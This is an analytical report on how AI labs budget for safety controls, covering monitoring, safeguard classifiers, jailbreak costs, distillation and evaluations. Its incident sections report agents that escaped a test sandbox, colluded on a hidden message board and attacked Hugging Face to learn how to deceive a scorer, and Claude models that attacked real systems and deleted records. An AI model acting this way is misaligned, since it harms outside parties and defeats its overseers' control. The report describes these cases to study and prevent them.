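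Coverage is the share of harmful events that happen where the lab is watching. Suppose a lab has 90% coverage, its detector recognises 90% of the events it covers, and its staff respond in time to 30% of the real alerts. The lab prevents 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 24%, of the harm. A perfect detector would raise this only to 27%, while responding in time to 90% of the alerts would raise it to 73%. Before paying for a more accurate detector, a lab should check whether its coverage or its rate of timely response is much lower than its detection rate.

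A lab needs separate estimates of these numbers for each of three kinds of monitoring.

| What the lab watches | What it records | What reads the record first | Acting in time means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks and computers | Logins, programs started, connections, amounts of data sent | Software that looks for known attacks and unusual behaviour | Cutting off an account or machine before data leave |
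| Users | Requests, answers, account and payment details | Safeguard classifiers | Blocking an answer, or closing accounts before a longer campaign succeeds |
| The lab's own AI agents | Instructions, written reasoning, commands, code changes | Another AI model | Stopping a command before it runs, or undoing it soon afterwards |

### Networks: the hours after an alert

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a typical setup, in which the company collects logs from all its infrastructure in one place and uses software to search them for suspicious patterns. The tools on its servers and staff computers mainly look for outside attackers and malicious insiders, though they may also catch a model that misbehaves. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has since expanded its monitoring of activity on each machine and set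 its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Blocking also helps the people who read the alerts, because an unexpected connection stands out when few are allowed.

The time available to respond to an attack can range from hours to weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used its models to break into other companies. At one software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another breach, they used a single stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks. A weekly review of unusual key use could have cut the third incident short, but it would have been too slow to stop the other two.

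A security team that works eight hours a day, five days a week, is at work for 24% of the week. If a three-hour attack starts at a random time, there is only a one-in-three chance that it overlaps with the team's working hours. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave. Two analysts on duty would cost about $5 million a year at the $500,000 per person assumed earlier. An outside monitoring service may be cheaper, but its analysts will know less about which transfers are normal at an AI lab.

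Software can respond to an alert faster than any analyst, so the lab has to decide which responses to automate. It can lock an engineer's account automatically even if most of the alerts are false, because a mistake might waste an hour of that person's time. Stopping a large cluster by mistake wastes about $200,000 an hour on the earlier figures, so a person on duty should make that decision. The insurance data link endpoint monitoring with fewer claims, but they don't separate the software's effect from that of the people who answer its alerts.

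### Users: nine real cases in 10,000 flags

Monitoring customers is harder because there are so many of them and so few are dangerous. Suppose a lab handles 10 million sessions a day, ten of which are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will produce about 10,000 flags a day, and all but nine will be false alarms.

If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, reviewing every flag takes 834 hours a day. That requires 104 people working eight-hour shifts every day, or about 146 employees working five days a week. Assuming each reviewer costs $100,000 a year, the total is $14.6 million a year. Reviewers who can tell a dangerous biology question from a student's homework would cost more.

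| Detector | Flags a day | Real cases among them | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10,009 | 9 | 146 |
| Catches 99% instead of 90% | 10,010 | 9.9 | 146 |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 1,009 | 9 | 15 |
| Original detector plus a second check that removes 99% of false alarms and 10% of real cases | 108 | 8.1 | 2 |

The second check loses about one real case a day and saves the salaries of 144 people. It reads only one session in a thousand, so it can be slow and expensive. The calculation assumes that the lab has measured what share of real cases the second check discards. If that share is 60% rather than 10%, the reviewers will see fewer than four real cases a day, and their workload will look almost the same.

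Many false alarms also make reviewers less careful. With 1,100 false alarms for every real case, a reviewer who marks every flag harmless will almost always be right. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find training tasks that reward a model for cheating, and a person decides what to do about each flagged task. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

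A lab can skip human review and block every flagged answer automatically. On the numbers above, this would block about 1,100 harmless answers for every harmful one. If each wrongly blocked answer costs the customer and the lab $1 in annoyance and lost business, automatic blocking is worthwhile when a harmful answer would do more than about $1,100 of expected damage. Whether the detector is worth buying therefore depends on the kind of misuse, since help with a biological weapon easily exceeds that threshold and help with writing spam does not.

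Some misuse is visible only across many requests. A hacking campaign, for example, may consist of hundreds of questions that a network administrator might also ask. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's second report on its own risks, says that Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can search across requests. The company had already caught several attackers who were using a customer's stolen account against that customer, and had found them only by this kind of search. Customers such as hospitals and banks that now pay for the lab to store none of their data would lose that option for these models, and some may leave.

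Account checks screen customers rather than individual requests. A lab can verify identities and payment details, refuse service in certain regions, and close the accounts of customers who break its rules. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Account owners filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans.

These figures give only a loose idea of how many bans were mistaken. Reversals were 0.4% of all bans and 11% of appeals. The true share of mistaken bans is probably above 0.4%, because many innocent people don't appeal, and probably below 11%, because people who did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal than someone running a thousand fake accounts. At ten minutes each, that half-year's appeals would also have kept about 70 staff busy full-time.

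### What do safeguard classifiers cost?

A safeguard classifier, which screens requests and answers, is usually a smaller model than the one it guards. If it screens an answer while the main model is still generating it, it can stop the answer partway through. This is the fastest form of user monitoring, because the classifier can decide without a reviewer. However, it uses computing power and leads the lab to refuse some customers.

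Monitoring now takes much less computing and causes far fewer refusals of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For the next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported about 1% extra computing and a refusal rate of 0.05%. Most of the saving came from checking in two steps, as in the last row of the table above. The first check uses very little computing, partly because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. It screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second check that uses much more.

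For a lab that spends $1 billion a year on running models for customers, the older system would cost $237 million a year and the newer one about $10 million. If each of the 10 million daily sessions were a single request, the newer system would cut wrong refusals from 38,000 a day to 5,000. Classifiers might rank below many other controls at the older price, but the newer system would cost less than the 146 reviewers.

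Anthropic made these measurements on its own traffic, for a narrow set of weapons topics. A classifier for hacking probably refuses legitimate requests more often, because people who defend networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. A lab should measure the refusal rate for each topic before it extends a classifier, and ask the affected customers how the refusals affected them.

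### How much does it cost to break the safeguards?

The best public comparison of what these safeguards achieve is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), for which the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models under the same conditions. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a reusable technique that gets a model to answer more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combined known techniques, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts.

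| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all the fields tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

On RAND's scale of attackers, an amateur with $1,000 could afford to break the first two models. Breaking the other two would cost more than the $10,000 budget RAND assigns to a professional working opportunistically, but far less than a crime syndicate's budget. The comparison is rough because FAR.AI measured the cost for a low-effort attacker who already has its toolkit. An expert could probably do better, since expertise multiplied the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold for some of the models.

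The test covered each model's safeguards as a whole, including its training to refuse, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from classifiers. FAR.AI also calls its results a floor rather than proof of safety, and it held some attacks back. But every weakness it found was to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Copying those defences should be one of the best uses of budget for the developers of the two weaker models, since others have already done the research.

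For developers whose models are harder to jailbreak, the value of spending more on safeguards depends on what models that are easier to jailbreak can do, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. If a $58 jailbreak of Grok gave the same help with a weapon, doubling the cost of breaking Claude from $14,000 to $28,000 would protect almost nobody. The higher cost would matter only for harm that Claude can help with and Grok can't. A lab should therefore put its strongest classifiers on the abilities where its model is clearly ahead of everything else an attacker could use.

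### Copying a model through its answers

Customers can also use ordinary accounts to copy the model itself by distillation, which requires collecting its answers in bulk. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about "industrial-scale" campaigns by Chinese companies. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

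Anthropic had already said in February that three of these companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made a similar accusation in April. White House official Michael Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can strip out safeguards.

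Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly routed their requests through many accounts and platforms. A classifier that reads one answer at a time has no reason to flag any of them, because the answers are harmless. The lab has to look for linked accounts, which requires stored data and investigators.

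Monitoring teams may have little time to catch a distillation attack. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they make the copying model noticeably better at coding, hacking or biology. A campaign would reach that number in ten days at 1,000 transcripts a day, and in less than three hours at 100,000 a day. The price of using the model is unlikely to deter attackers. At $15 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $15,000, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

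A lab can also make its model's answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original, and has a small model rewrite the remarks that Claude Fable 5 makes between the steps of a task. When Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on the altered transcripts, they clearly reduced those models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to find out why a model made a mistake.

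Anthropic expects weights to become a more attractive target as labs close the easier ways to copy a model, such as distillation. This is the switching problem from the ranking method, so a lab that invests heavily against distillation should raise its estimate of the chance of weight theft and rescore its weight security.

### Eleven months without a filter

A detector can't catch anything in traffic that doesn't pass through it. When Anthropic introduced classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, it left out the platforms where outside workers rate its models' answers. The error lasted until April 2026 and affected about 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so no alert could reach a reviewer.

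After discovering the gap, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 reread every message people had sent in that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate safety testing accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company could run this search only because it had kept the raw transcripts.

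The apparent lack of harm is reassuring about these workers, but it is weak evidence about the next gap. Anthropic concluded that other similar problems probably exist, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

Closing a small gap in monitoring can help more than improving the detector. Suppose a lab's classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests it checks, but 1% of traffic bypasses it. If harmful requests are spread evenly across traffic, the lab catches 89% of them. If half of them are in the unmonitored 1%, it catches only 45%. Improving the classifier's detection rate to 99% would raise that to 49.5%, while running the original classifier on all traffic would raise it to 90%.

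Finding gaps costs little compared with building classifiers. A lab can list every route anyone uses to reach a model, test each route daily with a harmless message that the classifier should block, and check that the message was both blocked and logged. For a lab with 500 routes and 10 million requests a day, this adds 500 requests. Keeping the list complete is harder. In Anthropic's case, nobody had thought of the rating platforms as a place where misuse could happen.

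### The lab's own agents

AI agents inside a lab write code, start experiments and run commands on sensitive systems. The lab can record their instructions, written reasoning and actions, and have another model read the record. In February, Anthropic monitored the coding agent for more than 90% of its employees and checked at least 10% of the agent's code changes and commands, along with the steps that led up to each one. This produced about 10,000 flags a week. Software filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

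By July the company had different rates for different kinds of use. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the coverage:

| Internal use | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Reasoning steps in the most common agent software | All |
| Other reasoning steps that involve tools | 5% |
| Potentially consequential actions in the most common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% |
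| Everything else | About 0.02%, not consistently |

Researchers now read about 50 cases a week. The second stage of filtering cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but thezvi notes that it also discards real cases, in two instances most of them. A cut of that size would reduce February's 10,000 flags to 54 a week, which one or two people can read. The lab has in effect set its detection rate by how much its researchers have time to read. Hiring a few more researchers and loosening the filter might be a better use of money than buying a more capable monitor.

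Sampling finds repeated behavior more reliably than single events. If an agent does something harmful once, a 0.2% sample has a 0.2% chance of including it. If agents do it a thousand times, the chance of including at least one instance is 86%. A low sampling rate is therefore enough to learn that agents often misuse passwords, but not to catch the one agent that copies out a model. According to rud.is, the hacking-test incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%.

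In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed because their jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, and in August it extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

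OpenAI says its monitor covers 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor examined tens of millions of agent runs over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none of the highest severity. That is about seven alerts a day, far fewer than Anthropic's flags, but the two companies count different things. The lack of highest-severity alerts could mean that no such incident occurred or that the monitor missed one.

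Staged attacks help to tell these apart. Anthropic's February monitor recognised 91% of 187 staged attacks in one set, 45 of 46 in another, and all five in a set based on real work. Five attacks are too few to measure the rate precisely, since a monitor that catches only 55% of such attacks would still catch all five about one time in twenty. Anthropic tested the monitor without the filter that followed it, so these rates don't show how many attacks would have reached a person. A lab should run staged attacks through the whole process, including the researcher's review of the result.

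The value of monitoring also depends on its speed. OpenAI's monitor reviews a run within 30 minutes of its end. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in half an hour, so a review that late can limit damage and lead to fixes but can't prevent the first harm. After the summer's incidents, in which models broke out of tests or attacked real systems, Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that can stop an action before it happens. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a person.

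An outside assessment suggests that labs will need more monitoring than they had early this year. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, draws on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including how they monitor their agents. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected this to change considerably within months. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, so a company could easily have avoided a bad result.

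A lab can afford to monitor all of its agents' activity if the monitor is much cheaper to run than the agents. Suppose a lab spends $200 million a year on computing for its internal agents, and a monitor uses a tenth as much computing as the agent it monitors. Monitoring all of their activity would then cost $20 million a year, monitoring a quarter would cost $5 million, and monitoring 0.2% would cost $40,000. Checking every command before it runs makes each agent wait. The lab can limit the delay by checking in advance only the commands whose effects it couldn't undo, such as those that delete data, change access rights or send files outside the lab, and checking the rest afterwards.

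## What do evaluations buy, if they block nothing themselves?

An evaluation reduces risk only if someone acts differently because of the result, for instance by adding a safeguard, delaying a release or fixing a flaw. A lab can therefore calculate what a test is worth by comparing its best choice with and without the result.

### What is a test worth?

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100 without safeguards. Safeguards cost 5 and reduce that loss to 20. With no test, the lab's expected cost is 10 if it never adds safeguards and 7 if it always adds them (5 plus a 10% chance of losing 20), so always adding them is better.

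With a perfect test, the lab would add safeguards only to dangerous models. It would bear a cost of 25 (5 for the safeguards and 20 for the remaining loss) 10% of the time, so its expected cost would be 2.5. Real tests make mistakes. If a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the expected cost has three parts:

- Dangerous and flagged: 8% × 25 = 2
- Dangerous and missed: 2% × 100 = 2
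- Safe but flagged: 9% × 5 = 0.45

| Test | Expected cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None (always add safeguards) | 7 | – |
| Perfect | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 4.45 | 2.55 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 10% | 6.7 | 0.3 |

The lab should pay no more for the test than the test saves. A test that catches half of the dangerous models is worth very little here, because the lab could do almost as well by adding safeguards to every model. If the catch rate fell below 46%, the lab would do better to ignore the test.

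A test is worth nothing if the lab would act the same way whatever the result. This can happen because managers have already promised a release date, or because they are sure whether the model is dangerous. Even a perfect test is worth 0.75 if the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and 0.5 if it has a 90% chance. Before paying for a test, a lab can ask whoever decides on releases what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing every time, the lab can spend the money on something else.

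Reviews sometimes change decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's governance, quotes court testimony that the company's safety committee twice formally requested that a model be delayed. The committee's requests for more data delayed other models. It is unclear from the testimony which test results, if any, prompted the delays.

### Capabilities, tendencies and defences

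Dangerous-capability tests measure how well a model can do harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer. Testers usually switch off safeguards and give the model plenty of computing power, because safeguards or too little computing power could otherwise explain a low score. In the example, the loss from missing a dangerous model is 75 higher than the loss from catching it, while flagging a safe one adds a loss of 5. Catching another 10% of dangerous models would therefore be worthwhile even if the share of safe models flagged rose by up to 16 percentage points.

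Other tests measure how a model tends to behave when nobody asks it to do harm. These results depend heavily on the setting. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. A good result in the customer setting would therefore have been poor evidence of how the same model behaves in a research setting.

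Letting a few staff use a model can reveal tendencies that prepared tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring and user controls before restoring limited access. The trial changed OpenAI's decision about access, but it also exposed the company to those failures.

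The decision is usually easier for a red-team test of a lab's own security, because the lab can fix what the testers find. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier, three weeks costs about $29,000. If fixing the weaknesses removed 1% of the $40 million expected loss in the insider example, it would save $400,000 a year. The lab would also have to pay for the repairs, but few other controls are likely to score as well. A lab that has never run such a test should probably start with one.

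### Computing costs and saturated tests

Published figures for evaluations cover staff and time much better than computing power. On 8 July, OpenAI started hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents, some with a far larger reasoning allowance than its products offer. If 20,000 agents used $50 of computing each, that round of testing would have cost $1 million. Searching the records afterwards also takes computing power. Anthropic filtered its 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read only the 9.2 million that remained. At an assumed 10 cents per transcript, reading those would cost $920,000, compared with $48 million for reading them all.

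A test is saturated when new models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. Two models have already solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. Once a lab expects every new top model to solve such a test, it should assume that each one has the ability and pay for the safeguards. If a model has a 90% chance of being dangerous, the test that catches 80% of dangerous models is worth nothing, because the lab should add safeguards even if the test finds no danger. The same test may still be useful for a small model that the lab hopes to release with fewer restrictions.

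The highest achievable score on an evaluation can also be below 100%. OpenAI's hacking test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved and that turned out in July to be dangerous. A model that solved the other 700 would score 78% and might seem to have room for improvement, even if the 198 were impossible.

### How did OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face?

ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. To succeed at a task, the model has to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access, but let them install software from Artifactory, a server that did have internet access. All the agents shared one Artifactory login. The incident developed over two months, and OpenAI's technical report describes several times when the company could have stopped it.

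| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, left each other notes on Artifactory, then reached the internet through it | One team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on Artifactory | Traced an alert to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline, removed exposed credentials and resumed testing |
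| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found 14 working Hugging Face credentials | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Followed up an alert, stopped the tests, and told Hugging Face and the public |

The agents were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. According to OpenAI, others refused to take part.

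Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents obtained the flags, so the attack gained them nothing.

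Impossible tasks were a major cause. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task outside this group. A lab could remove such tasks, or reward a model for reporting that it can't solve them. But some may only be very hard, and a lab that removed them all would lose the useful information it would get if a model solved one.

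The sandbox also depended too much on one server, Artifactory. Agents found previously unknown flaws in it, and no separate barrier stopped them from reaching the internet through it. OpenAI used monitors elsewhere to read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. The company later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

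Responses to earlier warnings were just as important. By late June, staff had linked the message board to a particular test, but the leaders who handled the July server failure did not learn of its significance. A better detector would have helped less than a rule requiring staff to stop any test whose agents had broken into another system.

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did so largely with its own AI tools. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, still unaware that its own models were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected.

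### What did the incident cost?

The agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and obtained credentials for its production systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

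The delay to research was probably OpenAI's largest cost. The company rebuilt the compromised cluster, stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI mentioned "significant cost" but gave no figure. At the earlier rate of $4.8 million a day for 100,000 chips, leaving that many idle for two weeks would cost $67 million. The real cost could be lower if OpenAI used the chips for other work, or higher if it lost customers because of the delay.

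### Why did Anthropic's audits give no warning?

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems, and it later found a fourth from January. The models were told that they had no internet access, but an error in a test environment built by an outside partner had left the connection open, so, unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't have to break out.

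Anthropic's assessment of the incidents describes what happened in each:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
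- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had kept describing the internet as a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Clearer evidence didn't meaningfully change Mythos 5's actions unless it was unambiguous.

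None of Anthropic's pre-release audits had shown that the models would behave this badly. The company had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, although they always said first, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

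Running more of the old tests would have been a poor way to find this problem. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had a 4% chance of including one. A single well-chosen exercise would probably have revealed the behaviour within a few attempts. Testers therefore need time to invent new situations, in addition to computing power for repeating existing tests.

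The failed audits also affect the value of future ones. If a lab had assumed that its tendency tests catch 80% of dangerous models, it should now use a lower figure for situations it has never tried. In the example, if the catch rate is below 46%, the lab should add the safeguards whatever the test shows.

### A security budget for testing

Hacking tests combine a capable model, an instruction to attack something and missing safeguards. That makes them among the most dangerous things a lab does with a model before release, so the possible harm from a test belongs in its price:

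net value = value of the result − cost of the test − chance of an incident × loss from it

Suppose the test that catches 80% is worth $2.55 million and costs $300,000 to run. If running it has a 5% chance of causing a $60 million incident, the expected harm is $3 million, and the lab loses $750,000 on average. If spending $500,000 on extra isolation cuts that chance to 0.5%, the expected harm falls to $300,000, and the lab gains $1.45 million on average. If isolation has no separate budget, the testing team has to pay for it out of the money for its tests and may be tempted to skip it.

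Some protection is very cheap. A lab can try to reach a known outside address from inside every test environment and refuse to start the test if the connection works. This would have prevented Anthropic's incidents if the error was already present when the tests started. The lab can also give each agent its own login details, so that one agent's access doesn't help the others.

Stopping a model like OpenAI's takes more than evaluations. OpenAI now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation. It also monitors the reasoning of its more capable models during tests that involve tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

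These measures don't spoil the test. A filter that refuses hacking requests would hide what the model can do, but a monitor that stops only attacks on real systems doesn't interfere with legitimate tasks. The monitor shouldn't be the only barrier, though. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Closing the network connection works even if both the model and the monitor mistake a real system for a simulated one.

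### What do outside assessors add?

A second test is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose an in-house test catches 50% of dangerous models, leaving an expected cost of 6.7. An outside team's test catches half of those the first missed and also wrongly flags 10% of safe models, independently of the in-house test. If the lab acts on a flag from either test, the expected cost falls to 5.23. The outside test saves 1.47, nearly five times as much as the in-house test did. If the outside team used the same methods and missed the same models, its test would save nothing.

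Outsiders who see only the finished model have a limited chance of finding anything different. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in selling or providing deeper evaluations, but the timeline supports its argument, since the first messages appeared during training and the main model involved was never meant for release.

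In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

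OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on scope, on-site work, disputes and publication.

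These arrangements are cheap compared with a delayed training run. Apollo's team amounts to two person-years, or $1 million at the assumed salary, and METR's six researchers would cost $3 million a year. The lab may not pay these salaries, since METR took no payment for its July investigation, but the lab's staff have to answer questions and find records. Outsiders with this much access also need the same access limits and logging as employees.

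There is already some evidence that outsiders find things a lab has missed. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and explained why the agents had sought access to Hugging Face. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and their scope excluded one of the most important failures, OpenAI's response to the early warnings.

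NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's new programme provides less access than it promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but makes the same complaint. A fixed scope may be enough for Transluce to judge a set of tests, but it makes unexpected problems harder to find, because an assessor can't follow evidence into a system that the agreement leaves out.

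SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is the most serious, because METR can publish a warning but can't stop a training run. Its work can still be useful, since publicity can influence a company and managers may want to know about problems. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

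A lab can make an assessment more valuable by agreeing beforehand which findings would pause a test or delay a release, and who has to respond. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate urgent findings. Quarterly reports alone could be too slow. OpenAI's agents left their first note on 12 May and were running code on Hugging Face's servers 60 days later, so an assessor who had seen that note would have needed to reach someone who could stop the agents well before the next report was due.

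## How would a whole budget be split?

Once a lab has estimated each control's cost and how much harm it prevents, it can compare evaluations, classifiers, access rules and buildings in a single list. But the law may require some of these controls, so the lab has to set aside money for those first and rank only the rest.

### What the law requires

The two most important sets of rules are California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

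Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and staff. But the law doesn't name any security controls, and its definite costs are for reporting. The company has to send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also has to give the staff who manage these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

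Under this rule, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a lab does not have to report a theft that causes neither.

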